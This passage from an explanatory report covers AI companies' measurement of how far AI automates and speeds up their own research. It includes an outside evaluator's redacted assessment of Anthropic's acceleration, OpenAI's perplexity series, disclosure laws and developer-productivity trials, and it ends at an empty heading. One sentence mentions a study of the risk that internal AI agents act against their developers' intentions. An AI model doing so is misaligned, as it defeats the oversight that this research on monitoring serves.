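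Human baselines need similar detail. GPT-3's early score on MMLU was above the 34.5% that ordinary online workers scored, but far below the benchmark creators' estimate of expert performance. Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and drew up a checklist. It includes how researchers recruited and paid participants, and whether people and models had the same instructions and tools.

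These standards make results easier to interpret, but a company can follow them and still publish only its favourable tests. To prevent this, it would have to name the tests in advance and report all of them.

### How companies measure the automation of their own research

The earliest figures developers reported were shares of code written with AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In April 2025 he said that well over 30% of the code staff submitted involved accepting AI suggestions. The second figure could include code that AI wrote only in part, so the two may not be comparable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

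A share of code does not translate directly into a speed-up of research. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the total speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, if writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.56 times faster. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

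In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, based on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes AL3, "collaborates", as AI doing large pieces of work under close human direction, and AL4, "leads", as AI completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

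IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and internal messages into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them the most detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. Human ratings of a random sample would help show how large the error is.

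Because the index counts tasks above a threshold, steady improvement can produce a sudden rise, such as the one from under 1% to 26%, followed by a levelling-off near 100%. If the level of automation varies between tasks along a bell curve with a constant width, the whole curve must shift by about 1.7 standard deviations to move the share above the threshold from 1% to 26%. A second shift of the same size would take the share to about 85%. A straight line through the two published values would therefore be a poor forecast.

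OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, and people still had to intervene in many of the longer tasks. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded itself.

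OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, and does not mean that agents could replace three researchers.

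| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2025 | Well over 30% | Submitted code that involved accepted AI suggestions |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Research and development work that Claude leads |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Agent-workdays for each human workday |

Each row of the table uses a different unit, so it can't be used to rank the companies. Even their counts of agents are hard to compare. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If they all ran continuously, they would do 90,000 eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day. At OpenAI's ratio, that would require about 29,000 people at work, almost certainly more than Anthropic employs. Anthropic may use far more agents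 per person, or it may count an agent as active when OpenAI would not.

### Proposals for a common measure of automation

Anthropic and OpenAI both use frameworks from Epoch AI, which makes a common measure more feasible. Anthropic uses Epoch's scale of automation levels, and OpenAI uses its classification of AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI classified the tokens its agents produced between January and August 2026 by phase. Output grew in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Token counts are a poor measure of importance, since a decision about which model to train may take only a few sentences.

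If each company reported the share of tasks at each automation level in every phase of research, outsiders could see whether AI had moved from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies would have to agree on a list of tasks and how to weight them, and keep both fixed long enough to show a trend. They would also need to measure how much faster research goes, because the levels describe only who does the work.

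Anthropic wants other companies to publish comparable figures regularly. OpenAI argues that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. On the LessWrong page *research acceleration*, OpenAI staff also ask other companies to release the same kinds of data.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

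On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports a series of measurements of the company's base models. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Such figures are usually trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

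Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values for better predictions. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the pretraining loss used in scaling laws:

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured all the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The table converts OpenAI's approximate figures, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in this field.

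| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Capability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Not known |

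The series gives forecasters some of the missing information about where progress came from. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and it is lower still for an unreleased model.

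This suggests that pretraining has become a source of rapid progress again. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. His main evidence is an analogy with the sudden progress in mathematics, which supports a forecast less strongly than the measured series does.

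The same series also puts GPT-5 1.05 units above GPT-4 on Epoch's original scale, nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A forecaster who had followed only perplexity would have seen almost none of this progress. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

Another weakness is that nobody knows the irreducible loss for this code, and progress will appear to slow as log-perplexity nears that floor. With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example and a floor of zero, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to 37 times as much effective compute, and the next fall to 0.70 would take another factor of 5. If the floor were 0.5, those factors would be about 9,000 and 190. A date for the next range therefore depends on a floor that the published figures do not determine.

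The early part of the series may not be consistent either. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reported that OpenAI replaced the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o. If a model has a log-perplexity of 0.90 on a text that the old tokenizer divides into 1,000 tokens, an equally good model with a new tokenizer that divides it into 950 scores about 0.95, because each token carries more information. That difference is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

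Companies can compare their models if they use the same test. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies also use the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. The result doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but companies would still need a shared text that none of them had used in training. The choice of text also matters. OpenAI notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what it trained them on.

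A model with lower perplexity doesn't always give more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 49% and a wrong token 51%. Its log-perplexity is 0.71, but its first choice is always wrong. A second model gives the right token 90% on eight tokens out of ten and 1% on the other two. Its first choice is right 80% of the time, but its log-perplexity is worse, at about 1.0, because of the two confident errors. Large models trained in similar ways are unlikely to differ this much, but small differences in perplexity deserve caution.

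The greatest weakness of the series for forecasting is its uncertain link to capabilities. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The series can support a forecast that base models will improve, but not yet a forecast of a particular new skill, because many other things improved over the same period and any of them could explain the past abilities.

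Pachocki also proposes that developers agree not to go below certain perplexity values until they can monitor AI systems better. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that he did not specify the milestone for better monitoring, how to measure it or who would verify it. Such a limit would give developers a reason to seek gains outside pretraining, which perplexity does not measure. Perplexity would then become a less useful guide to capabilities.

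### What developers have to disclose

Governments already require some disclosure, but the most useful figures seldom reach the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and methods, and to give this information on request to the EU's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The only information they have to publish is a summary of the training content.

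California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

| Law | What developers disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, methods and data | AI Office, on request |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | The public |
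| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | The public, with some parts removed |
| California's SB 53 | Serious safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public, with some parts removed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents | State authorities |

These laws mainly concern safety, so a company can comply with California's law without telling the public how much compute a model took or how many training runs failed. Reports on internal use could help forecasters learn about unreleased models, but California exempts these reports from its public records law.

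Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation figures and to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of evaluators working inside the company. Giving evaluators access helps public forecasts only if they are allowed to publish at least some of their findings.

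### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold information. Pachocki concedes that the perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The figures could also speed up rivals' work. If a company learns that lower perplexity came before major mathematical results, it has more reason to invest in pretraining, even if it learns nothing about the method. A detailed account of failed runs might be even more useful to rivals, because it would save them the cost of repeating those runs.

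Securities law can also discourage disclosure. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December 2026. Mowshowitz explains that if the company published a perplexity series now, investors could ask why its prospectus had left the figures out. He still wants the company to publish them once it can.

OpenAI's release shows that a leading developer can publish a pretraining series without revealing its architecture or training data. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, argues that the release proves the numbers cannot be very sensitive commercially. That goes too far, because publishing such numbers might hurt another company more than it hurt OpenAI.

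The case for secrecy is stronger for some facts than for others. It is weakest for the conditions of a published test, because they reveal little that helps a rival and the score is hard to use without them. Total training compute reveals more about a company's spending but not its methods. Disclosing failed runs and details of algorithms carries a more serious risk of speeding up rivals, but a delay would reduce that risk. Forecasters could still use a two-year-old record of failed runs to estimate how often runs fail, while competitors would gain much less from it.

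Delaying publication works badly for measures of research automation because they can change quickly. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Companies could publish such figures promptly as percentages and keep the underlying records private. Anthropic did this with its computing budget, reporting that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July, but not disclosing the total. Outsiders cannot check these percentages themselves, so their value depends on whether someone independent has seen the records.

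## An outside investigation inside a developer

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR's staff examine many of its unpublished records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward that month. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

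### How METR carried out the assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They investigated whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether bottlenecks might soon stop it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

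METR got most of the data it asked for. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic supplied. The table pairs the main items with the questions they can help answer.

| Data from Anthropic | Question it bears on |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Did capabilities improve faster? |
| Training compute in each area | Did larger training runs cause the change? |
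| Past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and inference | Did methods improve faster? |
| Headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances | Did more or better researchers cause the change? |
| Code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys | How much did staff use AI, and how much did they think it helped? |
| Documents on research that AI did autonomously | Could AI contribute without close direction? |

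METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know the most about measuring acceleration at the company. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have understood the records without this help, but it meant that much of the evidence came to METR through the company's own specialists.

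METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. In return for access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

### From benchmark scores to a growth ratio

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like Epoch's index, it places scores from many benchmarks on one scale, but most of its benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. According to the notes page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks when Anthropic described it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic combined its own results with Epoch's public data, but few scores link the two, so a model's AECI score cannot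 be compared directly with its public ECI score.

Internal benchmarks are less likely to have leaked into other companies' training data, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions or see whether Anthropic's researchers have been working towards them.

METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the later ones, then compared their slopes:

acceleration = slope after October 2025 / slope before October 2025

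METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year would then rise by 19 points a year.

The confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from how researchers do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The table shows how long Anthropic would need at each ratio to make the progress that used to take two years.

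| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | Time for two years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 22 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Highest result from the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 8 months |

At the low end, a two-year forecast would barely change. Ho and colleagues also found that fitting two lines often indicates an acceleration when there is none. METR's main interval lies well above 1, which makes a false positive less likely, but the lowest alternative result is close to 1.

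METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier capabilities, in which case the old rate and the ratio of 1.9 both need correcting. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could distort the comparison between companies. The two explanations would affect a forecast differently, and the ratios alone are not enough to tell which is right.

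METR also made an overall judgement, separate from the index calculation, that took the redacted evidence into account as well. It estimates the acceleration at about 2 but would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is looser than a 95% interval because METR attaches no probability to it.

### Why unreleased models changed the result

Anthropic had built more capable models than any it had released. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

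Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. A simplified example shows why later models matter. Suppose an index used to rise by one point a month, and a model released six months after October 2025 scores 12 points higher than October's best model.

| Months after October 2025 | Gain at the old pace | Gain with one jump of 6 points in month 6 | Gain if the pace has doubled |
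|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

The jump and the doubled pace give the same result at six months but differ by six points at twelve, so Anthropic's later models were especially informative. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out the single jump.

The three new models changed the estimate only modestly. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but both figures lie within METR's confidence interval. The three models came from one company within about four months, so one important advance could have raised all their scores.

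Epoch's public index shows much less acceleration, with the best score rising at a roughly steady rate since April 2024. Unreleased models and different benchmarks may each explain part of the difference. Anthropic could also have sped up by catching up with OpenAI, which would not raise the best public score. So a forecaster should not apply the ratio of 1.9 to the whole industry.

### What caused the acceleration

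METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would have produced only the old pace of progress. Compute would have had to grow much faster to explain the change.

To estimate roughly how much faster compute would have had to grow, we can assume that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and that compute had been growing fourfold a year, near the low end of the range for leading models. If compute had caused all the earlier progress, it would have had to grow by a factor of 4^1.9, or about 14, each year to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If it had caused only half, its contribution would have had to rise from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old total rate while the other causes contributed as before. That requires growth by a factor of 4^2.8, or nearly 50, each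 year. Either change would be hard to miss in records of training compute.

This doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because Anthropic could also have gained from a larger staff, more compute for experiments, better data or a few unusually good ideas. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has since grown. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

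The speed-up due to AI then depends on both the total and the share:

AI's speed-up = 1 + share × (total acceleration − 1)

A total of 1.9 and a share of 80% give the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred. With a share of 50%, the factor would be 1.45. The 80% is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain, so calculations that use it should be repeated with other values.

METR based the judgement partly on what staff reported. Interviewees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found the interviews and surveys hard to interpret but consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.

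In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

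Even if the answers were accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would only double the overall speed. Researchers still have to wait for training runs, check results and agree on what to do next.

Critics had raised similar problems with Anthropic's earlier surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. A rise in self-reported productivity from one model to the next may still indicate a real improvement if the company asks similar people the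 same question each time.

### How far the estimate applies

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that testers can check. The index concentrates on such tasks, and progress may have been slower on work that requires more judgement. The ratio also depends on the index's units, so Lewis's objection to comparing rates of progress applies here too.

A slow baseline is another possible source of error. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured for that period, the recent rate would be 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9 times. This would not affect a forecast that simply extends the recent rate, but it would considerably change one that attributes the acceleration to AI and expects it to compound.

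METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and a single trend line through the whole year could hide this. Further automation of research could also speed up progress. METR also saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact, contrary to the worry that it exaggerates progress on verifiable tasks.

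Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but considerable disagreement remained after they had seen the internal evidence. They had reason to be sceptical at the outset. Progress depends heavily on compute and each advance tends to be harder than the last, so a large acceleration would ordinarily require a large increase in something else. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The estimate deserves more weight because most of the assessors accepted it despite their earlier expectations.

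METR was less sure about the future. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it had little confidence in its final assessment. The lack of observed bottlenecks is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will continue.

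### Redaction and trust in the assessor

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR says it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but the redactions removed evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR therefore concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

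The redactions create a problem for anyone trying to make an independent estimate. METR formed its view with all the evidence available to it, but Anthropic chose what would remain public, so an estimate based only on the published evidence could be too high or too low. METR reduced this problem somewhat by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other companies "a roadmap", which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a stronger argument for withholding research methods than for withholding overall growth rates. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development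 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Redaction does not have to hide so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The Anthropic assessment, however, dealt with how the company makes progress, which is closer to its trade secrets.

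Trust in the result therefore depends partly on METR's independence. Donations fund METR, but it needs companies' permission to see their data, which could discourage harsh findings. Its record with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring, because the company gave it access in August even though METR had concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

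Another assessor could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's judgement. Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Either check would reduce the public's dependence on one organisation without making the evidence public.

### Comparison with Anthropic's own estimates

The assessment also tested how well Anthropic's public statements matched its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall speedup was more than twofold.

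METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but a reader of the public version could have taken "less than two" to mean that the factor was clearly below 2. According to KSL, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

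The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for the acceleration of research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, giving the range is more useful than saying which side the central value is on.

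Anthropic's later estimates moved towards METR's. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7. These figures agree reasonably well with METR's 1.9 but do not independently confirm it, because METR used Anthropic's index and much of the same data.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the thresholds in its policy. That analysis will be most useful to forecasters if it gives the slopes before and after October 2025, with and without unreleased models.

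### What embedded evaluators would add

METR's assessment covers one company over eleven weeks. Anthropic has committed to a more permanent arrangement, with outside evaluators working inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this on 12 September in an essay that called for slower development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

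McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from this commitment because the work had begun well before it. He called the assessment a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful, but mentioned no results from them. The pledges therefore do not yet provide evidence comparable to METR's assessment.

Evaluators who stayed inside a company could repeat the calculation whenever it finished a new model. If new models keep arriving at the same rate and progress stays steady, the standard error of the later slope will be about 2.8 times smaller with two years of data after October 2025 than with one, because both the number of models and the period they cover will double. Outsiders will eventually get scores for the released models, but evaluators inside the company could have them months earlier and could include models that it never releases.

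Evaluators could also follow a bottleneck as it develops. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed, which suggests that eleven weeks was barely enough to understand them. An evaluator could also record a forecast of the next model's score before training ends and check it later, which would directly test how well people with inside information can predict progress.

Evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI could help show whether the acceleration is limited to one company. They would need to use the same benchmarks and the same rules for including unreleased models. They would also need each company to agree in advance not to redact a few figures, such as the growth ratio and its confidence interval.

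## Evidence from AI systems used in real work

METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is based mainly on well-specified tasks, but a lot of paid work is less clearly defined. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, the goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Field studies include these complications because they follow people doing their own jobs, but researchers have less control over which tasks they observe and how they grade them.

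### METR's randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment of this kind, which METR carried out with tools from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

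The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The models they used are far out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The developers' misjudgment still matters because many estimates of how much AI speeds up research rely on people's reports of their own speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) published the results, which cover more than 800 tasks.

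| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 30% of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is then 15%, but a trial would find no saving if developers held back every task that AI speeds up.

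METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they could not say exactly how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's concern, since developers were most likely to hold those tasks back from the experiment.

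METR is now changing the design. Its options include paying more for short, intensive experiments, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would prevent developers from holding back selected tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to take part. Recruiting a fair comparison group therefore becomes harder as AI improves.

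### Gains at different stages of software production

Larger studies avoid this problem by observing people who choose their own tools, but the lack of random assignment makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that set a public target of doubling output. It counts pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. Developers reached 2.09 times their earlier number of pull requests.

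The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The gain also began when each developer started using AI, and very little of it appeared when the company announced the target. Longer hours explain only a small part of the gain, because developers' active days rose by only 8%, from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. However, the researchers had no records of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

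Output doubled only after a developer had used the tool for about nine months, so field data can lag behind the latest models. Some of the gain may come from practice and some from better models released during those months. A forecaster who attributes all of it to the models will overestimate how fast they are improving.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It used a matched event study, which compares changes among people who adopt a tool with changes among similar people who have not adopted it. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

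The gains were much smaller at stages closer to the finished product. The table's two figures for files and releases come from the summary of the study in Robeco's *Code vs. ship*.

| Output | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Code files written or edited | Nearly +300% |
| Commits | +180% |
| Software releases | +30% |
| Total use of apps in four marketplaces | No increase |

One person could accurately report that AI had nearly tripled developers' output, and another that it had raised output by 30%. The difference arises because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. With equal weights, the standard formula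 is:

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both set to 1 at the start, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 21% when AI effort doubles and by 26%, almost the maximum, when AI effort increases tenfold. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a huge increase in code can produce a modest increase in software. The limit would rise if AI took over the human steps, so a forecaster should not treat the 30% as permanent.

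Kwa (2026) reaches a higher estimate for researchers at Anthropic, who merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is only fourfold. Kwa calls the conclusion his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. There may also be fewer bottlenecks for research code than for commercial software, because researchers can use it in an experiment without releasing it.

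### Task records from OpenAI and Google

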